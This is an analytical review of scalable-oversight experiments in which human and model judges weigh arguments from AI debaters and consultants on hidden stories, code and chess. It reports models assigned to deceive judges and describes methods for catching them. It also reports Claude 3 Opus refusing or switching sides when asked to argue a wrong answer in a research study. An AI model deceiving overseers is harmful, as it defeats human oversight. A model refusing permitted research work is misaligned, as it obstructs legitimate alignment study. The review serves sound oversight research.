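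The penalty for extra rounds matters least to a judge who is already fairly sure. Another round is worthwhile if it would raise the judge's confidence from 90% to about 91.5%, or from 50% to about 63%. Judges competed on a leaderboard, but their hourly pay did not depend on their scores. They saw the correct answer after every session, so they could learn from their mistakes.

Humans judged all 413 sessions. Each session was either a debate or a consultancy, with either people or GPT-4 arguing, which made four settings.

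| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Share of the gap closed | Odds ratio | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 34 | 80% | 5.3 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 24 | 56% | 2.8 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 28 | 66% | 3.5 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 30 | 71% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

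The gains assume a starting accuracy of 50%. The shares assume a ceiling of 92.5%, which Michael and colleagues estimated by asking debaters, who knew the story, whether the answer marked as correct really was correct. The debaters called it a toss-up 10% of the time and favoured the other answer 3% of the time. The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the results with GPT-4 do not differ significantly from either.

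Human debate was the only setting in which judges' average score beat that of someone who immediately answers 50%. In human consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time but still averaged −1.24. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of this, and judges would have done no better than answering 50% even without it. They lost the rest by being overconfident when they were wrong. Even in human debate, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Calibration is part of a judge's ability, and this evidence suggests that most of these judges were worse at it than at picking the right answer.

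### Two perfect records

The paper covers differences in skill only briefly. The top two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and the top half of the judges were right in at least 90%. The paper does not include the number of debates each of the top two judged or a table of accuracy for each judge.

Suppose all judges were equally good, each with an 84% chance of being right in any debate, and the top two judged 18 debates each. A given judge would have about a 4% chance (0.84 to the 18th power) of getting all 18 right. Among a dozen such judges, there would be a 41% chance of at least one perfect record and a 9% chance of at least two. A few perfect records in a group of that size are therefore weak evidence that those judges were better than the others.

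There were only 154 debates, so at most eight people could have judged 18 each. Among eight equally good judges, two or more would have perfect records about 4% of the time, which makes luck alone a less plausible explanation. But this assumes that the two judges with perfect records judged equally many debates. If one judged 30 and the other six, the first record would have a probability of 0.5% and the second 35%. If all 19 participants had judged equally often, each would have judged about eight debates. A judge who is right 84% of the time gets eight out of eight a quarter of the time, so perfect records are common among people who judge few debates.

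Any two judges named in advance would together get all 36 right about once in 530 tries, however the 36 were divided between them. But nobody named these two in advance, and 19 people form 171 pairs, so the chance that some pair would do this is higher.

The other figure, an accuracy of at least 90% for the top half of judges, is no more conclusive. A judge with a true accuracy of 84% has a 51% chance of getting nine or more out of ten debates right, so about half of a group of equally accurate judges would reach 90%. Over eight debates, only about a quarter would, because seven out of eight is 87.5% and a judge would need to get all eight right.

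Getting 18 out of 18 must have taken some luck, unless the estimated ceiling on accuracy is too low. By that estimate, a judge who always reached the best possible verdict would be right 92.5% of the time and would have only a one-in-four chance of a perfect score. Michael and colleagues think the true ceiling may be higher, because debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had intended even when they disagreed with it.

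Psychologists who study lie detection have met the same problem with much more data. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported that Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo looked at individual scores across many studies, in which people distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time on average. The best individuals scored about 75%, no higher than the best scores expected from guessing, and experienced judges did no better than novices. In some earlier work, certain groups, such as secret service agents, had seemed unusually good at detecting lies, but *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites criticism that these results were a statistical fluke.

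*It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, an experiment with 123 judges, measured how consistent differences between judges are. The reliability of the judges' scores was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that the scores reflect only stable differences between people. The reliability of the speakers' scores, which measured how easy each speaker was to see through, was 0.94. The outcome therefore depended much more on the speaker than on the judge. Debate judges' skill may well be more stable, since they get verified quotations and an opponent who points out lies. But their records also depend on who argued in front of them, and a few skilful honest debaters could make a mediocre judge look excellent.

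### How wide the real differences may be

Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all four settings, mainly to check that debate still beat consultancy after allowing for who was judging. It did, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0487). The model treats the log-odds of a correct verdict (the logarithm of the odds) as the sum of four terms: an overall average, an effect of the setting, an effect of the judge, and an effect of that judge in that setting. It estimates a variance for each of the last two, and these variances can be converted into accuracies.

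| Setting | Judge one standard deviation below average | Average judge | Judge one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| AI debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The conversion assumes that a judge's general skill and their particular skill in one setting are independent, as the model's specification implies.

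On these estimates, judges differed in skill in human debate, but not by much. If the true differences are this size and each judge decided eight debates, about 15% of the variation in their scores would reflect skill and the rest would be chance. Each judge would have to decide around 45 debates for skill to account for half of the variation. A judge who was right in 18 out of 18 verdicts would have an estimated true accuracy of about 89%, a few percentage points above the average.

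Judges' accuracy varies more in consultancy than in debate. In the table, adding an opposing debater raises accuracy by about 20 points for judges in the lower part of the range and by less than 5 points for those in the upper part. Debate seems to make up for a judge's lower ability, since a weak judge with two human debaters does nearly as well as a strong judge with one human consultant.

That reading calls for caution because the model could not have found less spread among judges in consultancy than in debate. It uses human debate as the reference, with the setting-specific variance fixed at zero, and each other setting adds its own variance, which cannot be negative. However, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) provides separate evidence for the same pattern, finding that 21 screened judges varied less in debate than in consultancy.

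The other reason is that the table describes groups of judges rather than individuals, so the low scorers in consultancy may not be the same people as the low scorers in debate. The paper does not report whether the best debate judges were also the best in consultancy. The model implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the two skills, measured in log-odds, but this is partly because it assumes that each judge has the same general skill in every setting. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited the data from the experiments in the university's archive, so other researchers can compare the judges one by one. The comparison would still be rough, because 96 consultancies among 19 people is only about five each.

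Practice may also account for some of the variation. The top two judges judged 23% of all the human debates, more than twice an equal share, and may have become good by judging so many with feedback after each one. Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July. By the time regular feedback sessions began, the participants were used to judging human debates but were still learning how to deal with consultants and AI. Some of the spread in those settings may therefore come from judges being at different stages of learning.

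### What went wrong when judges were wrong

Michael and colleagues read every session with human debaters or consultants that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, allowing several tags per session. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy, so each verdict accounts for about four percentage points.

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts, debate | Share of wrong verdicts, consultancy |
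|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | | |
| Missed a clear argument for the correct answer | 38% | 20% |
| Followed a false intuition that the dishonest side had encouraged | 29% | 24% |
| Stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Relied on the honest side's superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Stopped immediately after changing their mind | 8% | 4% |
| Gave in to rhetoric and style | 8% | 8% |
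| Failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | | 52% |
| **Honest debater or consultant** | | |
| Used the available evidence poorly | 46% | 20% |
| Did not respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Said something false and got caught | 8% | 4% |
| Made a confusing case | 4% | 4% |
| **Question** | | |
| Wrong answer key or false premise | 13% | 4% |
| Turned on small differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
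| Needed large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 8% |

Judges missed a clear argument about equally often in both formats, in 9 of 154 debates and 5 of 96 consultancies, which is between 5% and 6% of sessions. Debate judges look twice as inattentive in the columns because these are shares of mistakes, and debates produced fewer mistakes per session. The formats differed much more in how often evidence never reached the judge, which was a cause of 13 wrong verdicts in the 96 consultancies.

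The paper does not break the mistakes down by judge, so it can't show directly that better judges avoided particular ones. But two judges had perfect records, and the others made all 24 mistakes in debate, judging 94 of 118 debates (80%) correctly.

### Patience

A third of the wrong verdicts in debate came from judges who stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Stopping early keeps the debaters from answering each other. In one transcript, the question was whether a character called Robert felt emotion about killing a man. After one statement from each side, the judge raised the probability of the wrong answer from 50% to 70%, remarked that there was unlikely to be any follow-up, and ended the debate before the debater for the correct answer could reply.

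If more patient judging had corrected all eight of these verdicts, accuracy in human debate would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, because several of the verdicts probably had other causes too. Correcting half of them would have raised accuracy to 87%.

The scoring rule already made it worthwhile for fairly confident judges to continue, so it is odd that they stopped. Michael and colleagues suspect that they had not accounted for the time and effort another round takes. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. This would take the decision away from the judge, so patience would no longer separate good judges from bad ones. Inattention, the most common failing of debate judges, is harder to fix with a rule.

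### Getting evidence out of a liar

In consultancy, no second debater points out what the consultant has omitted. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. In 13 cases, judges failed to extract the missing evidence. If they had extracted it in 10 of those cases and then decided correctly, consultancy would have matched human debate's 84% accuracy. Better questioning by judges could therefore, in principle, have made up for the lack of a second debater.

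Two transcripts about the same question show how a second debater can help the judge. A Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge must decide whether he wants to cause trouble for the Americans or to have someone else take the blame for his own operation. In the debate, the honest side quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer. In the consultancy, a different judge read eleven replies from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer and asked sensible questions, including what a debater for the other side would cite. The consultant admitted that the police had arrested the Cubans but left out the planted invoice. The judge suspected that something was missing but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

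Another consultancy went better. In the story, convicts agree to have their bodies altered for work on other planets, and the judge had to identify the main benefit of doing so. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted a phrase about the advantages of altered bodies. The judge kept asking for the surrounding text, noticed a gap in the passages the consultant supplied, and insisted on seeing the missing words, which said that hardly anyone wanted to be altered. After nine replies, the judge gave 90% to the correct answer, a shorter sentence in return for efficient labour. The final score was about −0.55 after a 0.4-point penalty for the eight extra rounds, while leaving at once would have scored −1. Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations and call the second outcome untypical.

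The participants collected methods of this kind in their feedback sessions. They advised judges to demand many quotations, name the exact lines they wanted extended, and sometimes ask for passages at random. A judge could also argue for the other answer, which would make the consultant look for evidence against it. It also helped to ask for evidence against the other answer rather than for it, because a consultant could simply claim that no supporting evidence existed. Dishonest consultants, in turn, learned that seeming cooperative worked well on a suspicious judge.

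GPT-4's lies were easier to catch. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for a correct one. Participants found that if they asked it to summarize the whole story or give its view of the other answer, its reply often revealed that it was lying. It also quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, so judges who did not question it learned almost nothing. Judges' estimated accuracy varied most in AI consultancy, from barely better than chance to nearly perfect, perhaps because those who knew what to ask did very well and the others did not. With only 76 sessions, that estimate is the least certain of the four. These questions also worked because GPT-4 was bad at lying, which Michael and colleagues attribute partly to its training to be helpful and honest, so the skills judges learned in 2023 may not work against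 a more capable liar.

### Mistakes that belonged to the debaters

Better judges would not have prevented every error. In 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts in debate, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In five, the honest debater did not respond to the opponent, and in three the question was faulty. A judge who cannot see the story cannot know about evidence that neither side mentions, although a persistent judge can ask.

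If stronger debaters make fewer of these mistakes, judges of the same ability should become more accurate, but dishonest debaters would also become stronger, so the net effect could go either way. Michael and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters, who were more skilled. As expected, judges were more accurate with the humans in debate (84% against 78%) and less accurate with them in consultancy (74% against 80%), but neither difference is significant by itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* similarly found that judges became more accurate when debaters were stronger, but not when consultants were trained to persuade.

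Sometimes the honest debater and the judge are both responsible for a mistake. In a debate about a mind-reading officer and a spy called Evelyn, the honest debater invented a second woman to explain a killing that Evelyn had carried out. The opponent pointed out that only two people had been present, and when the judge asked for proof of the second woman, the honest debater gave none. The judge put 99% on the wrong answer. A better judge would also have caught the lie, and might well have voted the same way. But the lie concerned a side issue, and the judge was responsible for being so confident. The judge lost 6.6 points before the penalty for rounds, but would have lost only 1.7 by putting 70% on the wrong answer.

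## People and language models as judges of the same reading task

Most of the debaters at New York University were people, and the 87 debates between copies of GPT-4 were largely inconclusive. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues used only language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They gave the same kind of question about a hidden story to human judges and to model judges of several strengths, and concluded that debate "is robust to variation in judge skill". Their results only partly support this claim. If it were fully true, an average over all judges would tell us most of what we need to know.

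### Debates between copies of a model

In the main human experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for three rounds. They wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words per round, while consultants could use 300. Software marked each quotation that matched the story as verified, and judges were told to distrust all others. Each debater wrote sixteen versions of every argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, chose the one it rated most persuasive.

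The questions were about science fiction stories in the QuALITY dataset. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds had answered correctly. The test used 47 of these questions, each with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

People judged static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy. In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript, while in interactive debate the judge could question the debaters after each round and read their replies in the next. Consultancy worked the same way, except that in the static version GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant before a person read the transcript. Over 953 verdicts, people were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Debate's advantage was clear in the static versions (p = 0.001) and barely significant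 in the interactive ones (p = 0.048).

### From thirty judges to twenty-one

Khan and colleagues recruited thirty people through Pareto, an annotation company that vetted them for fluent English and strong general reasoning, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person judged 24 practice questions on easier texts and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 questions on the hard stories without feedback. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they rated low. They dropped nine people in all, seven or eight of them for low agreement, so they can have dropped only one or two for their explanations alone.

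The researchers ranked the workers by agreement rather than accuracy because they wanted a method that would work without known answers. When they later ranked the workers by accuracy, the order was very similar. This suggests that researchers can use agreement to pick out the better judges, at least when most judges are usually right.

The screening was still noisy. Over 24 questions, the score of a judge whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of about eight points. Half of the questions were consultancies, in which each consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. A judge who faced nine dishonest consultants out of twelve would probably score lower than an equally good judge who faced three.

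Screening of this kind makes the effect of ability harder to detect. If ability follows a bell curve and the screening measures it perfectly, removing the bottom 30% of people raises the average by half a standard deviation and shrinks the spread among the rest by 30%. This doubles the number of verdicts needed to detect a given relation between ability and gain, because that number grows with the inverse square of the spread. If half of the variation in the screening scores was luck, the spread shrinks by only about 14%, and the number of verdicts needed rises by a third.

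The loss of the nine also matters because they were the people most likely to show whether debate stops working below some level of ability, and Khan and colleagues do not report how accurate they were. Even these nine had passed Pareto's vetting, so they were probably not weak judges compared with the general public. The 88% therefore comes from people selected first for reasoning and then for judging. Screening may also have narrowed debate's lead over consultancy. People who trust too easily do worst with a dishonest consultant, so removing them should raise accuracy in consultancy more than in debate.

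### How much the remaining judges differed

Each of the 21 judges decided about 23 debates and 23 consultancies on the test questions. As in New York, the judges differed more in consultancy than in debate. The extra variation came from consultancies in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. When the consultant argued for the right one, judges differed about as much as in debate.

Chance explains some of this pattern, because scores vary more by chance when accuracy is closer to 50%. If all 21 judges were equally able, and were right as often with an honest consultant as in debates, chance alone would give their debate scores a standard deviation of about 7 points and their consultancy scores one of about 8. Each judge had only about eleven consultancies with a dishonest consultant, and scores on those would have a standard deviation of about 14. Khan and colleagues show the spread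 of scores but do not separate skill from chance, so the real differences between these judges could be small in both protocols.

Between four and eight people judged each question in each version, and a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If every judge had an independent 88% chance of being right, a simple majority of five would be right 98.6% of the time. The judges' errors were thus fairly close to independent, and there can have been few questions that nearly every judge got wrong. But each judge read a newly generated debate on the question, so voting also averaged over good and bad debates. The researchers leave open how much of the improvement came from this and how much from correcting careless judges.

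Their analysis of mistakes attributes most of the wrong verdicts in debate to the debaters. About 57 debates ended in a wrong verdict, and in 67% of these the debater for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Judges' inattention contributed to 25%, accidental clicks to 4%, faulty logic to 2% and misleading intuitions to 5%. Together, these judge mistakes affected at most 36% of the wrong verdicts, so replacing these 21 judges with ones who made none of them would have raised accuracy from 88% to about 92% at most. Better judges could have helped more in consultancy, because in 74% of the wrong verdicts there the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

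### Practice and calibration

Before the test, the judges practiced for five weeks in seven smaller experiments, giving 2,362 verdicts while the researchers tried different debater models and prompts. Their accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in all of these experiments and in the test. But each batch had new questions, and the debaters changed from GPT-4 without any selection of arguments to GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of sixteen, so the judges could have improved modestly without a visible rise in accuracy.

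Unlike the judges in New York, these judges got no feedback on their answers after the practice week, because the researchers wanted to limit learning. The experiments therefore cannot show how much practice with feedback would help. In January 2024, after the main test, the judges read debates between copies of Claude 2.1 and between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which were weaker debaters than GPT-4. Although the judges had two months of experience by then, they were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so the debaters' skill affected accuracy more than the judges' experience did.

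Calibration did change, and training is a likely reason. During the practice week, judges saw a score that rewarded accurate confidence ratings, but many thought it meant they should always be as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score and had everyone complete a one-to-two-hour calibration exercise from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the test, people were underconfident about debates, while the judges in New York had been overconfident. In static debate, judges gave at least 75% confidence to 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. The other verdicts must then have been right about 77% of the time, although judges gave each less than 75% confidence.

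### Questions from the judge

Judges were exactly as accurate in interactive debate as in static debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. With about 240 verdicts in each version, the true difference could be as large as six percentage points in either direction.

The mistakes suggest why questions might add little. The most common problem was that the honest debater never quoted some of the evidence, and a judge who has not read the story would not know to ask about it. The debaters were also told to answer the judge in whatever way best supported their own side. In the second round, each debater was prompted to point out the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, so the debaters were probably already raising many of the objections that a judge would have raised.

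In consultancy too, accuracy did not differ significantly between people who asked their own questions and people who read GPT-4-Turbo's, although one might expect questions to matter more when no opponent raises objections. One successful questioner in New York needed nine replies from the consultant. In this experiment, judges could question the consultant only twice before the final argument and got no feedback from which to learn better methods. The result therefore applies to short exchanges with judges who had little training in asking questions.

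An average could also hide differences between judges. If good questioners gained from interaction and poor ones lost track of the argument, the two effects could cancel out. Each human judge had only about eleven interactive debates, far too few to tell. Every model judge did somewhat worse in interactive debates, where a copy of GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions.

### Comparing people with a model

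The table compares the 21 people with GPT-4-Turbo, the most accurate of the model judges.

| | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Accuracy with debate | 88% | 76% |
| Gain from debate (points) | 28 | 28 |
| Share of the gap to 100% closed | 70% | 54% |
| Odds ratio, debate against no help | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | 10 | 22 |
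| Share of consultancy errors that debate removed | 45% | 48% |
| Odds ratio, debate against consultancy | 2.1 | 2.7 |

People and the model gained the same number of points, but people closed more of the gap and had the higher odds ratio. The tie in points is partly an accident, because people's starting accuracy of 60% comes from a different set of questions. The researchers measured it in January 2024, after the main test, by asking judges to answer 24 other questions without a transcript. They collected 480 answers, but the number of questions matters more, because people who have not read a story tend to find the same answer plausible. If the share of judges answering correctly has a standard deviation of about 25 points across questions, the standard error of the average is about five points. The true starting accuracy on the 47 test questions could easily have been 50%.

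If people start from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, they gained 38 points, with an odds ratio of 7.3. GPT-4-Turbo's 48% is also no different from guessing, and starting from 50% it gained 26 points, with an odds ratio of 3.2. On this comparison, people gained more by every measure. It is probably the fairer comparison, since the story was hidden from both.

People closed more of the gap than GPT-4-Turbo, whether the ceiling for people is set at 89% or 100%. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it had the whole story, and closed about 63% of the gap to that ceiling. Khan and colleagues did not test people with the story, so they cite the 89% that QuALITY's own readers achieved on hard questions. They treat this as a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every untimed reader got right. People closed 97% of the gap to 89%, and 70% of the gap to 100%.

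With the story in front of them, GPT-4-Turbo and people both answer roughly nine questions in ten correctly, but people were 12 points more accurate as judges of debates. The ability to answer questions from the text therefore doesn't explain why people judged better, and the comparison doesn't identify what does. The people had practised with feedback and passed a screening. Model judges had several biases that the researchers had to work around, such as preferring longer arguments and sometimes accepting unverified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and was more than 98% confident both times. People and models also seem to find different things persuasive. Human judges' accuracy was very similar for debates between copies of Claude 2.1 and debates between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, although model judges had rated Claude 2.1 a much stronger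 debater.

Accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy by 22 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 10 for people. Most of the difference comes from the model's low accuracy in consultancy, which was only 54%. People resisted dishonest consultants fairly well without a second debater, while the model hardly did. Debate removed a similar share of the errors made in consultancy for both, 48% for the model and 45% for people, though the odds ratio was higher for the model, at 2.7 compared with 2.1. A second debater may have helped the model more by making up for some of its weakness against dishonest consultants, but the size of that effect depends heavily on the measure.

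### Stronger and weaker models

Comparing model judges avoids some of these problems because each model can read the same transcripts. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B as judges and reran the protocols on 400 questions. Stronger models judged debates more accurately, but a judge's strength made hardly any difference to accuracy in consultancy.

The researchers also calculated how much of the gap between judges' accuracy without the story and their accuracy with it each protocol closed. Debate closed about 60% of the gap, more than any other protocol, and among these models its advantage grew as the judge became more capable. In consultancy, the share fell as the judge became more capable. Stronger models could evidently make better use of an opponent's objections, but they were no better at finding fault with a single adviser.

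The judges ranked in the same order of accuracy however strong the debaters were. The researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection among drafts, and had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates. More persuasive debaters led all three judges to more accurate verdicts, and GPT-4-Turbo was always the most accurate.

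Stronger judges were also better at telling debaters apart in the tournament. In one match, GPT-4-Turbo, using the best of 32 drafts, faced GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the best of eight, and each argued both sides. The GPT-4-Turbo judge preferred the stronger debater 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude 2.1 and 70% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge who ignored the arguments would have preferred the stronger debater 50% of the time.

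GPT-4-Turbo had an unfair advantage in these comparisons because a copy of it had selected the debaters' drafts, choosing the arguments most likely to persuade that judge. Its accuracy as a judge fell when the researchers used GPT-4-Base to select the drafts instead. This advantage cannot explain its whole lead, because it was also the most accurate judge of debaters that wrote only one draft. But it probably makes the gap between strong and weak judges look wider than it is.

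Stronger judges also handled longer debates better and gained more from worked examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell markedly when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Reading up to four past debates with the correct verdicts raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points but did nothing for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Further training on 569 examples from the New York debates did help GPT-3.5-Turbo when it learned only to name the correct answer, and it caught up with Claude 2.1. It got worse when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

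Some of these models may not have been capable enough to judge debates. Dan Valentine, who ran the human experiments, wrote in an online discussion of the paper that GPT-4-class models seemed to be the least capable ones that could judge reasonably. Debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal, but by his account it helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and showed no clear benefit for GPT-3.5.

### Is debate robust to the judge's skill?

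Khan and colleagues call their findings robust because they held for different debater models, different judge models and people. They are right if "robust" means that the results point the same way for every judge. Debate beat consultancy for each model judge and for people, and stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts for every judge in the tournament. But the size of the gain varied widely between judges, from no clear benefit for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 28 points for GPT-4-Turbo.

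The human results add little to the case. The 21 human judges had passed two rounds of selection, and the debaters' poor choice of quotations limited how much the judges' skill could matter. Similar accuracy among these judges would not show that debate works for weaker ones.

A larger problem is that all the positive results come from an information gap. The researchers had first tried a skill gap, which failed. They had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4 on question sets such as MMLU, with no text hidden, and it did no better than when answering alone. They suspected Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than a single model answering alone on nine of ten question sets. They also tried graduate-level science questions, which GPT-4 answered correctly less than 40% of the time, but the debaters did not know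 enough to argue persuasively.

These failures are weak evidence against debate. Valentine pointed out that the group spent only a few weeks on these tasks before moving to QuALITY and had not trained any models for debate. The debaters also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. But a claim about judge skill should also hold when weaker reasoning is the judge's only disadvantage. The weaker models that judged QuALITY debates also could not see the story, and when Claude 2 had the same information as the stronger debaters, debate did not help it. Later in the year, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar division in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate was better than direct answering when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden.

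## Judges who lacked the skill: non-programmers and chess players

Khan and colleagues tested a skill gap only with language models as judges, and debate did not help those judges. Two small projects tested a skill gap with people. In one, people who could not program judged arguments about what a piece of code does. In the other, weak chess players chose their moves on the advice of three stronger players, two of whom were lying. These judges could see the whole function or the whole board, but lacked the skill to make full use of it.

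### Non-programmers and a piece of code

In 2024, researchers at New York University ran two pilots, which one of them described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. For each question, the judge saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one real and one invented by GPT-4. The judge could also search the web. Copies of a language model served as the debaters and consultants.

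The five judges could not program, but all had worked on Khan's debate experiments, so they were used to weighing arguments from AI. In each pilot, every judge decided two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions. The first pilot used GPT-4-Turbo and easy functions. The second used Claude 3 Opus and harder problems, like those in programming job interviews.

| | Pilot 1 (GPT-4-Turbo) | Pilot 2 (Claude 3 Opus) |
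|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Probability on the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Probability on the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |
| Searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Debate beat guessing by 30 percentage points in both pilots. Consultancy, which the researchers expected to be the weaker protocol, beat guessing by 50 points in the first pilot and 40 in the second. Half of the consultants in the first pilot were lying, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 5 out of 10. The second pilot was an easier test than it looks. The average probabilities that the researchers report for honest and dishonest consultants are consistent only if eight of the ten were honest, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have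 scored 8. The actual judges rejected both liars, and their one mistake was to disbelieve an honest consultant.

### What the judges went by

The judges' written explanations describe problems that can be noticed without any knowledge of programming. Many judges had caught a model contradicting itself. One debater claimed that even numbers are more likely to be palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards), denied it a turn later, and then conceded that its own answer was implausible. Judges also noticed evasion. One consultant had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world", and when the judge pressed for a justification, it appealed to the function's "unique, conceptual logic". In the second pilot, a judge noticed a consultant claiming that 14 is less than 5.

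Some judges worked out the answer themselves, which was possible in the first pilot because the functions were so simple. One function only adds the three previous numbers in a sequence, so anyone who can add can find that the answer is 24, not 21. The pilots had no condition without an adviser, so we do not know how many questions these judges would have got right alone.

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on the same question, about a function that seems to convert 8 to base 3. That conversion would give 22, but the printed code subtracts where a converter would divide, so it returns 222. This may have misled the judges, since a debater can argue for 22 just by saying what the function appears to be for, but arguing for 222 requires getting a non-programmer to follow the code line by line.

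Judges could also be right for poor reasons. One accepted a consultant's answer because the consultant gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The evidence was a list of four values that the function computes. The answer was correct, but the third value was wrong. The judge could not have known this, and a consultant that lied consistently would have passed the same test. Judges in the coding pilots sometimes used a critic's objection to check something themselves and sometimes just took the critic's word. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports later experiments with code and logic, recommends checking which way judges use objections.

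The search tool could have helped judges verify more, but they rarely used it and searched badly when they did. Several searched for a single variable name from the function, not realizing that the programmer had made it up. The researchers found this discouraging. In principle, a clever liar could invent false rules for Python that are consistent with each other and match what a layperson would expect a word like "sorted" to mean. Only an outside source could expose such a liar, so in a realistic test many verdicts should depend on well-aimed searches. One reader of the write-up pointed out that judges could have asked both debaters what to look up. Knowing what to check is evidently part of a judge's skill, and these experienced judges had little of it outside the kind of task they had practised.

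### Why the researchers blamed the setting

The researchers dropped the project but did not count the result against debate. They had included consultancy partly to check whether the experiment imitated a situation in which an AI system understands far more than its judge and can exploit this. In that situation, a lying consultant should often fool a non-programmer, but none of the seven dishonest consultants in the two pilots fooled a judge. Judges were also right in 19 of 20 consultancy cases, which left debate almost no room to do better.

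The models were bad at deception for different reasons. GPT-4-Turbo argued in generalities instead of making concrete claims about the code, whatever the prompt. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed all such hints. On easy questions it still often refused, or switched sides and argued for the correct answer. Harder questions reduced this problem, but then the honest models made many mistakes too. The researchers also gave the models a step-by-step record of the code running, with a falsified version for the dishonest side, but the models still made obvious errors.

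They did not try fine-tuning a model to deceive, or using one that had never learned to refuse. They considered using an automated judge to test prompts more quickly, but noted that a model that judges better is also more likely to know the answer already, so it would have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming.

The pilots were too small to compare the protocols. Judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time. Even this estimate treats the verdicts as independent, although they came from five people and eight questions. The judges were unlikely to be guessing in debates, since guessing would produce 16 or more correct verdicts out of 20 less than 1% of the time. Each judge gave only four verdicts per pilot, which is too few to show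 whether any of them judged better than the others.

### Two games of Deception Chess

Chess has an advantage over code for studying judge ability because players' ratings measure their skill before the experiment begins. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game of a project meant to imitate a person's dependence on AI advisers. A weak player faces a computer while three stronger players discuss each move with them in a group chat. The computer ought to beat the weak player but lose to the advisers. One adviser is honest and two want the player to lose, and the player does not know which is which.

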